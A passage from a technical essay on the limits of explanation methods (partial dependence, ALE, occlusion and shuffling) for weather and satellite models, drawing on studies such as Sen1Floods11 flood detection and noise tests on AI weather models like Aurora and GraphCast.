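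$$\frac{2 - (-0.95)}{\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}} \approx 9.4$$

conditional standard deviations from the expected one. Neither +2 nor −1 is remarkable by itself. A second neighbour makes matters worse: if the cell lies between two cells at −1, in a row where the correlation falls to $0.95^2$ at two steps, the gap is about 13.

This happens often, and not only at extreme settings. If we pair the values of the two cells at random, as permutation does, about half of the pairs have one value more than three conditional standard deviations from what we would expect given the other. In the original data, about 3 in 1,000 do.

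Changing one weather variable while holding another fixed can also produce implausible inputs. *TSCoNet* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for rainfall and temperature in 50 cities, reports a correlation of 0.80 between minimum and maximum temperature. Setting the standardized minimum to +2 while the standardized maximum stays at −1 puts their difference 4.7 standard deviations from its mean, and may well make the minimum temperature higher than the maximum. Rainfall had a correlation of only 0.25 with the minimum and −0.02 with the maximum, so changing it should conflict less with temperature, though the new value can still conflict with rainfall nearby or on the previous day.

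Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, trained random forests to predict simulated maize yields from 37 climate variables, most of which correlate with one another. They note that shuffling one variable could produce a growing season that has frost days but a minimum temperature well above freezing. A common remedy is to shuffle correlated variables as a group, but they point out that this is hard when nearly all the variables are correlated, because the group would include almost the whole dataset.

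People still apply partial dependence to single time steps. *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025), which presents a deep network that forecasts the next day's maximum temperature, plots curves for several lagged inputs and takes them as confirmation that the network learned physically plausible relationships. The curve for the maximum "feels-like" temperature two days earlier slopes gently down, and the paper suggests that a slight cooldown often follows hot, humid weather.

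A simple formula shows why that reading is risky. Suppose a model predicts today's temperature as $1.2a - 0.2b$, where $a$ is yesterday's temperature and $b$ is the temperature the day before that. Partial dependence on $b$ slopes down, but the formula equals $a + 0.2(a - b)$, which continues the recent trend. After two equally hot days, it predicts a third equally hot day. The slope is negative only because the method raises $b$ while holding $a$ fixed, which can turn a warming trend into a cooling one.

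### Choosing what counts as one variable

When the input is a sequence of maps rather than a table with one variable per column, the analyst has to decide what to vary, and none of the obvious choices is satisfactory.

The smallest input a partial-dependence plot can vary is one cell at one time step, and varying it has almost no effect on the prediction. Suppose more rain everywhere would raise the predicted mean NDVI by 0.06, and each of the 491,520 rainfall numbers in an EarthNet2021 sample contributes equally. Each number then contributes about $10^{-7}$, or roughly two rounding steps in the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. The curve for that cell could therefore look flat even if the network uses rain.

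At the other extreme, we could treat the whole rainfall series as the variable. Even if we ignore differences across the scene and allow only ten levels of rain at each of the 30 time steps, the series has $10^{30}$ possible settings. At a million forecasts a second, trying them all would take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ years.

The analyst therefore needs a rule that varies the whole series with a single number. Each rule traces one path through the possible settings, and the result can depend on which path the analyst picks. For example, an invented series has 20 dry steps and 10 steps with 6 mm of rain a day, so it averages 2 mm. The model counts rain only up to 5 mm a day, as if the rest ran off. Here are three ways to raise the average to 3 mm.

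| Change to the series | Resulting series | Mean rain | Mean rain the model counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps at 0, 10 at 6 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Add 1 mm everywhere | 20 steps at 1, 10 at 7 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 20 steps at 0, 10 at 9 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Make five dry steps wet | 15 steps at 0, 15 at 6 | 3 | 2.50 |

An extra millimetre a day has a clear effect, no effect or an even larger effect depending on how it is added, though the model and the average rainfall are the same each time. A plot with "mean rainfall" on its horizontal axis doesn't show which way the rain was added. The three changes also differ in realism. Adding 1 mm everywhere may be the least natural, because it removes every dry spell.

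### How averaging cancels opposite effects

Warmth can help plants in spring and dry them out in summer. If a network has learned that each extra degree raises the predicted NDVI by 0.02 in spring scenes and lowers it by 0.02 in summer scenes, a dataset with equal numbers of both gives a flat partial dependence curve. With 70% spring scenes, the curve for the same network rises by 0.008 per degree. Opposite effects in dry and wet regions, or in valleys and mountains, can cancel out in the same way.

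This also happens with real data. Goldstein and colleagues modelled depression scores from a clinical trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, but the ICE curves showed predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction, a range equal to almost 20% of the observed scores. The model predicted that married patients would generally do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

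ICE curves help less when the opposite effects occur within one sample. An EarthNet2021 sample can run from spring into high summer. If an analyst raises the temperature throughout, the gain in spring may offset the loss in summer and leave even a single scene's curve flat. Varying one month at a time would separate the effects but make the series less natural, because the temperature would jump suddenly at each end of the month.

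### Marginal plots and accumulated local effects

The conditional average that Friedman considered and rejected avoids impossible combinations by using only samples whose value is close to $v$. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the result a marginal plot, or M plot, though some software uses that name for partial dependence. An M plot involves no extrapolation, but it mixes the effect of rain with that of temperature, as the earlier table of three scenes showed.

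Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), also uses only samples that already have about the right value, but averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(z, W) \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - c.$$

Here $W$ stands for all the other inputs, $z_0$ lies near the bottom of the variable's range, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data. To estimate the curve without derivatives, one divides the range into intervals. For every sample in an interval, the model predicts once with the variable at the interval's upper edge and once at its lower edge, while the other inputs keep their real values. One then averages the differences within each interval and sums these averages from the lowest interval up to $v$.

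An invented example with six scenes shows how the three methods differ. The two scenes with 1 mm of rain a day have temperatures of 24 and 22 °C, the two with 3 mm have 18 and 16 °C, and the two with 5 mm have 12 and 10 °C. For these six scenes, the model predicts NDVI as 0.20 + 0.02 × rain + 0.01 × temperature. Its training data included no hot, wet scenes, and it outputs an arbitrary 0.10 for any scene with at least 4 mm of rain a day and a temperature of at least 20 °C.

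| Method | Rain = 1 | Rain = 3 | Rain = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| M plot | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| ALE, plus the mean prediction of 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The partial dependence curve drops at 5 mm because the method assigns heavy rain to the two hottest scenes, which then receive the arbitrary value of 0.10. The M plot falls steadily because wetter scenes are cooler and the model predicts lower NDVI for cool scenes. ALE recovers the rise of 0.02 per millimetre because it subtracts two predictions for the same scene, which removes the influence of temperature. Between 3 and 5 mm, for example, it uses only the two coolest scenes, and each gains 0.04.

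Apley tested this on neural networks. The true outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly equal in every sample. In 50 repetitions with 200 samples each, the ALE curves were always close to the truth, while many partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Yet the networks explained about 97% of the variation in cross-validation, nearly the most that the noise allowed. Good forecast scores therefore don't show whether partial dependence curves are accurate, because the test samples come from the same narrow band as the training samples.

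Partial dependence and shuffling-based importance scores don't always go wrong on correlated data, even though both methods can create unrealistic inputs. In census records of 30,162 people with 12 inputs, Apley found that the partial dependence curves were nearly identical to the ALE curves. Sweet and colleagues replaced the shuffled values in their crop data with artificial ones that preserved many of the correlations, and the importance scores stayed about the same. However, both studies used models based on decision trees, with a few dozen inputs at most and tens of thousands of samples or more, so they are weak evidence about a network that accepts millions of numbers.

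### Importance from accumulated effects

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, extend ALE from curves to importance scores. The simplest score, the variance of the ALE curve over the data, misses variables that act mainly in combination with others, because their local effects cancel in the average. Zhu and Apley therefore keep each sample's local effect and join these effects across intervals into many separate curves, linking samples with similar values of the inputs that seem to modify the effect. The variance of this whole collection of curves is the variable's total importance.

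Their comparison with permutation importance used 10,000 simulated samples with four inputs, and the second and third inputs had a correlation of 0.9. By construction, the first two inputs were equally important and the third less so. A neural network, boosted trees and a random forest each explained about 97% of the variation, as before. Permutation importance ranked these three inputs correctly for the network, with scores of 2.31, 2.32 and 1.58, but it put the third above the second for the forest, with scores of 2.29, 1.87 and 2.01. The new scores had the right pattern for all three models.

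Zhu and Apley found that the neural network extrapolated better here than the two tree-based models. But the 10,000 samples covered the four dimensions densely. When they trained networks on only 200 samples of two almost equally important inputs, permutation importance varied widely between networks. In the most extreme case, it was 0.20 for one input and 0.93 for the other.

### Why ALE does not simply extend to whole fields

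*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, recommends ALE for high-dimensional, autocorrelated data, in which each value resembles the ones before it. This is sound advice for questions about one numerical input at a time, but Zhu and Apley's own tests used two to ten inputs. On a field, choosing the variable causes much the same trouble as before.

For a single cell, ALE starts from real maps and moves that cell's value from one edge of an interval to the other. If ten intervals hold equal numbers of samples from a normal distribution, the middle ones are about 0.25 standard deviations wide. This is less than the conditional standard deviation of 0.31 in the example of two neighbouring cells, so the altered maps remain plausible. The outermost intervals are much wider, so the cell's value can again end up far from those of its neighbours. When the cells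 are nearly identical, as rainfall values within an EarthNet2021 scene are, no practical interval is narrow enough. The curve would also be uninformative, since one cell hardly affects the forecast.

Treating the time steps as a set of interacting variables is not feasible. ALE takes $2^m n$ predictions for $m$ variables and $n$ samples, far fewer than the $K^m n$ that partial dependence needs for a grid of $K$ values per variable. But with 30 time steps and 23,904 training samples, ALE would still take about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ forecasts. The samples would also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, since 30 steps recorded only as wet or dry allow about a billion. Apley's plot of two variables, age and working hours, already had empty cells, and he does not expect people to use ALE for more than two variables at once.

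Applying ALE to a summary such as mean rainfall is more promising. One could sort the samples by their mean, shift each series slightly up and down, and accumulate the differences between the resulting forecasts. This takes two forecasts per sample, or 47,808 for the EarthNet2021 training set, and every altered series stays close to a real one. But the analyst still has to choose how to shift the series, because many different series have the same mean. Adding a little rain at every time step would give a different curve from multiplying all the rain by a factor slightly above one.

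The accumulated curve is also harder to interpret than it looks, because its lower part comes from dry scenes and its upper part from wet ones, so it may describe no scene that exists. Apley's example is the function $f = x_1 x_2$, with two standard normal inputs whose correlation is $\rho$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is flat, while the ALE curve is the parabola $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2 - 1)$. Both curves follow from their definitions. Apley considers the choice between them largely academic, since with such a strong interaction no curve for one variable should stand alone. This caution will often apply to weather data, where the effect of rain depends on temperature, soil and season.

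In a more recent survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) write that explanation methods still have difficulty with highly correlated inputs and with dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time. Weather and vegetation are dynamical systems, and models of them take highly correlated inputs.

### The defence that the curve describes the model

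A defender of partial dependence can accept every calculation above and still maintain that the curve is correct, because by definition it shows the fitted function's average output after a variable is overwritten. In the example with six scenes, the model does output 0.10 for hot, wet weather, which the partial dependence curve reflects and the ALE curve does not. That output matters to anyone worried about faulty sensors or a climate with more hot, wet summers.

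Zhu and Apley similarly treat the fitted model as given, and if it is a poor model, they attribute misleading importance scores to the model rather than the method. They still want methods to avoid extrapolation. These positions are compatible because a model can be accurate where it has data and arbitrary elsewhere. For example, their three models were equally accurate and had learned the same relationship from the same samples, but permutation importance ranked the inputs differently for each kind of model.

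The defence gives no way to tell which parts of a curve come from the data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the quality of 5,000 white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score fell and then rose as the pH increased. The rise occurred where the dataset had no such wines, so the researchers judged it an extrapolation, probably driven by the trend among stronger wines. They could detect this because they had marked each wine's real pH on its curve and coloured the curves by alcohol content.

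Such marks are enough with two inputs. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the value is plausible given the other inputs, but this requires an estimate of the conditional distribution. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average could attribute one input's effect to another, much as an M plot does. For a rainfall field, plausibility depends on thousands of neighbouring values as well as on temperature, pressure and the preceding weeks. An analyst who could model all of that could generate realistic weather directly, and would have little reason to overwrite one variable at a time.

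## How networks respond to masked, shuffled and noisy inputs

Perturbation methods rely on the premise that part of an input mattered if replacing it changes the prediction. But the replacement also adds new content, and the network may respond more to that content than to the loss of the original.

### Information loss and replacement effect

Suppose a mask replaces region $R$ of an input $x$, which gives the perturbed copy $\tilde{x}$. Let $m$ be the average prediction over all realistic inputs that match $x$ outside $R$. Then

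$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{f(x) - m}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{m - f(\tilde{x})}_{\text{replacement effect}}.$$

The information loss is the average drop in the prediction when the region's actual content is replaced with realistic content inferred from its surroundings. The replacement effect is the further drop caused by the particular values inserted. Suppose a network gives a flood a probability of 0.90, realistic fillings of the region would give 0.80 on average, and a grey square gives 0.50. The measured drop is 0.40, of which only 0.10 is information loss and 0.30 is the replacement effect. The two parts can also have opposite signs and cancel, so an important region may appear to have no effect.

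A perturbation method measures only the sum, and separating the parts would require realistic fillings for the region. Even without them, if two replacement values give different scores to the same region of the same input, the difference comes entirely from the replacement effect, because $m$ depends on the mask but not on the replacement value.

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) warned that covering part of a picture in green may give a classifier evidence for grass. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined pixel flipping, a pixel-by-pixel version of the deletion measure, and found that the prediction falls both because information is lost and because the inputs are off-distribution. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the systematic distortion caused by off-distribution inputs "missingness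 bias" and notes that it can make a model misclassify inputs that still contain the relevant features. The distortion can be large in LIME, which by default replaces about half the regions at once.

### What a mask breaks

A mask over part of a weather map makes the field discontinuous at the mask's edge. For example, a mask might lower the pressure inside a square by 10 hPa on the 25 km grid that many global weather models use. The pressures inside and outside the square are both ordinary, but in the middle latitudes, a 10 hPa difference between neighboring cells corresponds to a wind of about 330 m/s, several times stronger than in any hurricane. The wind maps in the same input are unchanged, so the pressure and wind are also no longer physically consistent.

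Masks can also break the order of events. If a storm crosses three successive maps and a mask covers it in the second, the storm disappears and then returns farther along its path. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* points out that shuffling a series destroys its autocorrelation, and that the noise LIME adds to a series can create values that are impossible given the preceding ones.

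Convolutional networks usually detect edges in their early layers, so the outline of a masked square can itself be a strong signal. Blurring the square, as Gaya-Morey and colleagues did with video, softens the outline but leaves some of the original content in place, so the method no longer measures the effect of removing that content.

### Replacement values that carry meaning

Zero is not a neutral value in satellite images, just as it is not in EarthNet2021's rescaled weather data. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image and that some radiation is always present in the near-infrared bands.

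In one example, a network classified an ordinary colour image as agricultural land with a confidence of 0.90. Blacking out a rectangle that covered part of the farmland raised the confidence to 0.99. With most of the image blacked out, the confidence was still 0.38.

The occlusion method covers one patch at a time and records the drop in confidence. It would give this rectangle a score of 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09, which would mean that a piece of farmland is evidence against farmland. Klotz and colleagues offer two reasons why such scores go wrong. A black rectangle is off-distribution, so the network's output is unreliable, and the farmland extends well beyond the rectangle, so enough remains to support the classification. The remaining farmland explains why the confidence did not fall, but not why it rose. Either the black rectangle itself counted as evidence for farmland, or it covered something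 that had counted against farmland, and one image isn't enough to tell which.

Classes that cover large areas are common in satellite images, where every pixel belongs to some type of land cover and there is no background in the usual sense. The prediction for such a class hardly changes unless a mask replaces most of the area, so LIME gives all the regions nearly equal scores, as it did for some of Rashid and colleagues' photographs. In a photograph of a bird, hiding just the head may change the prediction.

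### A benchmark on flood detection

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested how much the replacement value and the shape of the regions matter. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, to separate water from land in satellite radar images from Sen1Floods11, a set of about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 × 512 pixels from eleven floods. Radar works through cloud, and water usually looks dark in the images because it returns a weak signal, but mountain shadows also look dark.

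They replaced one region at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere. If $A$ is the area that the network first labelled as water and $y_p$ is the probability of water at pixel $p$, the relevance of region $R_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{p \in A \setminus R_i} \big( y_p(x) - y_p(\tilde{x}_i) \big),$$

where $N_i$ is the number of pixels in the sum. A positive score means that replacing the region made the network less sure of the water outside it. A negative score means that it became surer, so the region counts as evidence against water.

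| Replacement | What goes into the region | Resulting relevance map |
|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | The lowest value in the image | Mostly positive everywhere, higher on land than on water |
| Class mean | The mean of the image's land pixels | Signs change from scene to scene |
| Local constant | One value drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the surroundings | Like the class mean, with more local variation |
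| Patch substitution | A random patch from another image | Like the class mean, with stronger contrast |
| Pixel shuffling | The region's own pixels in random order | Shorelines and narrow rivers stand out |

The channel minimum is the clearest example of a replacement value that carries its own meaning. It falls in the range that the network associates with water, so masking land with it is like inserting a small, unnaturally dark lake. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the contrast with the brighter land disturbs the prediction, which makes almost any piece of land look important. The scores on land were nearly constant within each image, as expected if they depended more on the inserted value than on the content it replaced.

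To compare scenes, they sorted the images into five groups. The table shows which class had the higher relevance in each group under three of the replacements.

| Scenes | Channel minimum | Class mean | Pixel shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: mostly water | Land | Land | Land |
| II: wide rivers, much water | Land | Water | Land |
| III: narrow rivers | Land | Land | Water |
| IV: tiny branches and fragments | Land | Land | Water |
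| V: isolated spots of water | Land | Water | Water |

All three replacements agree only in group I. In group II, the class mean gives water positive scores and land negative ones, while shuffling does the reverse for the same images and network. Two people who each saw only one of these maps could draw opposite conclusions.

Differences between the rows need more caution than differences between the columns. The sorting used seven properties of each image, four of which described its relevance map under the class mean, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat in the class-mean column. The sorting did not force the columns to differ from one another.

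By the decomposition above, the differences between columns come from the replacement effect, but they can still be informative. Shuffling keeps a region's pixel values but destroys their arrangement, so its maps suggest that the network depends on continuous shorelines. Replacing a region with the class mean removes brightness and texture together. Each map shows the effect of one particular alteration, not how much a region matters in general.

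The class mean, local constant and patch substitution produced similar maps, but their agreement is closer to one test repeated three times than to three independent tests. Most pixels in the dataset are land, so a value drawn from the surroundings or a patch from another image usually looks like land too. When Schlegel and Hänsch averaged the maps over several random draws, the averages moved towards the class-mean result.

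### Patch size and the faithfulness test

The size of the regions also changed the maps. Schlegel and Hänsch used squares with sides of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, as well as superpixels of similar size. If the squares don't overlap, they take 4,096, 256 and 16 model runs per image. Larger patches received larger scores because they altered more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also gives the river and its banks a single score, and a long block of time steps can combine wet and dry weeks in the same way. Superpixels followed the outlines better than squares, but at equal size, shape made little difference to the range of the scores.

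To find out which maps were faithful, they used the deletion measure but tracked the Dice score instead of the network's confidence. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true water and equals 1 for a perfect match, so it should fall early if a map's ranking is faithful. They first replaced regions with Gaussian noise, but this failed because the network labelled the noise as water regardless of what it replaced, and no longer detected real water reliably. They therefore replaced water pixels with the image's mean land value and land pixels with its mean water value.

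With this version, the channel minimum did poorly on the 44 test images without heavy cloud. The Dice score stayed near 0.8 until about 60% of the most relevant regions had been removed in group I, and 85–95% in groups III and IV. Under the class mean, the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals in group II and the first 10% in group V, but fell slowly in the other groups. Shuffling did well in groups III to V and poorly in I and II. In every case, the maps that ranked water above land did better. The replacements all agree in group I, but they all did poorly there.

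Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps which rank water first match the network's reasoning better. However, the way their test is scored favours such maps. The relevance score leaves out the replaced region, so it measures that region's influence on water elsewhere. The Dice score, by the formula they give, covers the whole area originally labelled as water, including the parts already replaced. Turning water into land therefore lowers the Dice score directly, while altering land can lower it only by affecting nearby water. A ranking that listed the water first would do well even if the network relied heavily on the surrounding land.

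They are wary of the good results for shuffling. In scenes with small fragments of water, shuffling mixes the fragments with land, and the network may be reacting to the broken boundary. If so, the map highlights water for the wrong reason, and the deletion test can't detect this.

### Weather models that start from noise

Unlike a flood detector, which labels an image once, a weather model usually predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then takes its own prediction as the next input, so it may remove a disturbance over many steps or amplify it. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise as strong as each variable's standard deviation to the starting weather of eight AI models.

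The weather models responded very differently to added noise. Aurora and SFNO removed it and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced it but drifted towards unrealistic fields. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast. FuXi diverged quickly, as it does without added noise.

The type of architecture alone does not predict how a model reacts. Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all use a three-dimensional Swin transformer, which applies attention within local windows, yet each behaved differently. Lehmann and colleagues also retrained small versions of Aurora and SFNO to see which design choices affect stability in long forecasts without added noise. When they trained the small Aurora to predict the change in the weather instead of its next state, its temperature forecast blew up after 72 days. The same change made the small SFNO more accurate. They suspect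 that SFNO benefits from a direct connection between its input and output.

Aurora also recovered when Lehmann and colleagues replaced all its weather maps with a picture of a cat. Within about 50 steps, or twelve and a half days, it was producing realistic weather with normal seasons.

The forecast that follows the cat is realistic but wrong, because it describes plausible weather unconnected to the weather on the starting date. In the noise experiments, the difference between the clean and noisy forecasts first shrank as the models removed the noise, then grew as the two forecasts moved towards different weather. For Aurora and SFNO, it finally levelled off. At that stage, the difference is roughly as large as that between two unrelated weather states, and it should be much the same whichever region the noise had affected. Perturbation-based importance scores for a late forecast day would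 then carry little information about the regions, and scores for earlier days would depend on the day chosen.

A model that amplifies noise causes a different error. The difference between GraphCast's forecasts with and without added noise grew exponentially from early on, so a region's importance score would depend heavily on how well the replacement values triggered that growth. In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability starts in the smallest features of the maps and spreads to larger ones. Sharp mask edges also add small features, so they would probably have a similar effect, although these experiments used noise rather than masks.

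In another experiment, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January with the date of 1 June. Within days, both forecasts had moved to conditions typical of June. A perturbation test would rate the date as extremely important for the season of the forecast and the starting temperature as unimportant. That correctly describes how the models handle a conflict between date and weather, but real inputs never contain this conflict, so the test can't measure how much the weather contributes when the two agree.

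### Very small disturbances

If large changes produce unrealistic inputs, one might try very small ones. A slight change to a weather map keeps it close to real weather, which should limit the replacement effect. But this tests how sensitive the forecast is to a region, rather than what would happen without the region's content.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied how such disturbances grow. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, because errors in small, fast features spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it means that ever better measurements of today's weather bring less and less improvement in the forecast. The AI models they tested with typical training data lack it. A disturbance of size $\delta(0)$ grows roughly as

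$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\, e^{\lambda t},$$

with the same slow rate $\lambda$ for small and large disturbances.

If a disturbance's growth rate does not depend on its initial size, neither does the ratio $\delta(t)/\delta(0)$, so the AI model has a well-defined sensitivity, which is convenient for an explanation method. In a physics-based model, the ratio keeps rising as the initial disturbance shrinks, so a score for "one unit of change" would depend on how small a change the analyst made. The AI model's stable score describes the model accurately, but it can greatly understate the atmosphere's sensitivity.

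Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to the training data, which leave out small features and fast changes. They trained twelve networks with the same architecture and loss function on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Disturbances grew slowly and at a constant rate in networks that received only the slow variables. When networks received both kinds of variable at short time steps, disturbances grew rapidly, at a rate that depended on their size.

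The official Pangu-Weather models behave similarly. The four versions, all trained on the same weather record, predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. Small disturbances grow slowly in the 24-hour version but fast in the 1-hour version, where the smallest grow fastest. The 1-hour version's forecasts also remain useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The same slight change to a weather map could therefore appear trivial in one version and decisive in another, so an analyst would have to report the time step along with any importance score.

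### Measuring the distance from the training data

Several measures describe how far perturbed inputs lie from the training distribution. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability, $k_h$, with width $h$, on each of the $N$ training samples $x_i$ and adds the bumps up:

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_h(\tilde{x} - x_i).$$

A perturbed input with a low density is far from all the training samples. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets instead. With $X, X'$ drawn from the real data, $Y, Y'$ from the perturbed data, and $k$ a function that is large for similar pairs,

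$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

It is zero if the distributions of real and perturbed samples are the same, and it grows as samples become more similar to others in their own group than to those in the other group.

In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced values in four synthetic time-series datasets with zero, the mean, or random values drawn from the dataset's distribution. They calculated the log density and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for each type of replacement. A higher log density and a lower MMD mean that the altered series are closer to the real ones.

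| Dataset | Numbers per series | Log density: zero / mean / random | MMD: zero / mean / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 50 | −36.7 / −36.5 / −53.9 | 0.077 / 0.078 / 0.024 |
| SeqComb-UV | 200 | −90.1 / −83.0 / −100.1 | 0.167 / 0.111 / 0.009 |
| SeqComb-MV | 800 | −257.0 / −230.3 / −260.2 | 0.248 / 0.074 / 0.026 |
| LowVar | 400 | −432.0 / −429.3 / −474.5 | 0.105 / 0.095 / 0.104 |

The two measures support nearly opposite choices. Random values have the lowest density on all four datasets but the best MMD on three. On FreqShapes, the log density is about 17 lower for random values than for the mean. If these are natural logarithms, the density is roughly 30 million times lower.

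The geometry of high-dimensional data probably accounts for much of this. If a stretch of $d$ values has variance $\sigma^2$ at each step, the squared distance from a flat line at the mean to a typical sample is about $d\sigma^2$, while the squared distance between two independent samples is about $2d\sigma^2$. The flat line is therefore closer to typical samples than they are to each other, so its estimated density is higher, even if no real series is flat. MMD penalises flat lines because a set of them is easy to distinguish from real data. Random values do better on MMD because their spread is realistic, although they may jump about in a way that no real series does.

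An analyst who reports only one of these measures can therefore make either replacement look better. Both measures also become harder to estimate as the dimension grows, and these series contain at most 800 numbers, compared with 2,457,600 for the weather input in EarthNet2021.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* measures the bias caused by masking directly, as the shift in the overall distribution of predicted classes. If a flood detector labels 10% of pixels as water on real images and 60% on masked ones, the masks themselves must be causing the extra water labels, unless they mostly covered land that had stopped the network from labelling pixels as water.

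*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares ways of replacing removed parts of an image, from a simple mean to infilling by diffusion models. Its R-OMS score, as Schlegel and Hänsch describe it, is the classifier's confidence in the reference class after part of the input is removed. The idea is that off-distribution replacements tend to lower this confidence, while plausible ones preserve it.

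The R-OMS score is most useful for comparing replacements on the same masks, because they then all lose the same information. On its own, a low score could also mean that the mask covered the object. A high score isn't always good either, because the black rectangle on the farmland would score 0.99, higher than the untouched image.

### Whether a robust network solves the problem

A defender of perturbation methods could reply that only fragile networks fail this way. If a network tolerates noise and gaps, unrealistic inputs should not distort its output, which should reflect only the information that remains.

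However, this robustness is limited. SFNO removed noise of one standard deviation, but its forecasts diverged rapidly when the noise was ten times stronger. Aurora recovered from the cat picture, but its forecasts degenerated when Lehmann and colleagues left the weather intact and randomised the fixed maps of coastlines, soil and terrain. Testing Aurora only on corrupted weather would not have revealed this weakness.

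A stable output also does not necessarily remove the replacement effect. To do that, the network would have to return $m$, the average prediction over realistic fillings of the region. After a severe disturbance, Aurora returns one plausible forecast, which may be far from that average. The flood detector labelled Gaussian noise as water, which is also an ordinary output for such a network.

The defence would hold for a network trained on masked inputs, with the same kinds of mask and the same replacement value as the explanation uses. Masked inputs would then be part of its training distribution, and a well-trained network would learn to predict from the unmasked values. An existing network trained without such masks would have to be retrained, and the retrained network may rely on different inputs from the original.

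Lehmann and colleagues trained a small Aurora without any of the fixed maps, and it produced stable forecasts with normal seasons. A model can therefore learn to forecast without the maps, even though corrupting them ruins the forecasts of the model trained with them. The researchers point out that corrupting a trained model's inputs and training a model without those inputs test different things.

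## Realistic inputs that the training data barely cover

An analyst may avoid the problems with masks and produce weather that a meteorologist would accept as real. According to Verma and Saha, the network's output may still be unreliable if its training data contained no similar patterns. That is plausible, but it leaves open how similar the patterns must be. AI weather models regularly make good forecasts for days unlike any in their training data, yet they can fail on storms that differ from those in the data only in being stronger.

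### Impossible, unobserved and rare weather

Weather can be unfamiliar to a network because it is impossible, because nobody has observed it yet, or because it is rare.

Verma and Saha vary rainfall by adding between −2 and +10 mm to every value in a dataset whose average they put at about 1.5 mm. The lowest setting makes the average rainfall negative. The altered series keeps its natural ups and downs, but no real dataset could contain it because rainfall cannot be negative.

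Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is possible but absent from the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created one from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found small changes to the starting conditions that sent Fiona along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

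Rare weather is in the record, but not often. The world has five to seven Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class, in an average year, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

Even when rare events are in the training data, they have little influence on each step of training, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *VLBM*, show. A network learns by following the gradient of its average error, which gives the direction in which the error changes fastest. If a share $\rho$ of the samples is unusual, the gradient is

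$$\nabla R = (1-\rho)\,\nabla R_{\text{common}} + \rho\,\nabla R_{\text{rare}},$$

so with one unusual sample in 1,000, a training step is almost the same as it would be without any. This slows the learning of rare events but need not prevent it. Once the network fits the common samples well, their gradient is close to zero, and the rare samples can supply much of what remains.

### Counting weather combinations in EarthNet2021

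Verma and Saha's published counts give a rough measure of coverage. They sorted the weather series of 23,904 training samples by shape and found nine patterns each for rainfall and pressure, and seven for each of the three temperature series. These patterns allow

$$9 \times 9 \times 7 \times 7 \times 7 = 27{,}783$$

combinations. The samples occupy 784 of them, or 2.8%, with about 30 samples in each on average. The spread is uneven, since one combination alone holds 465.

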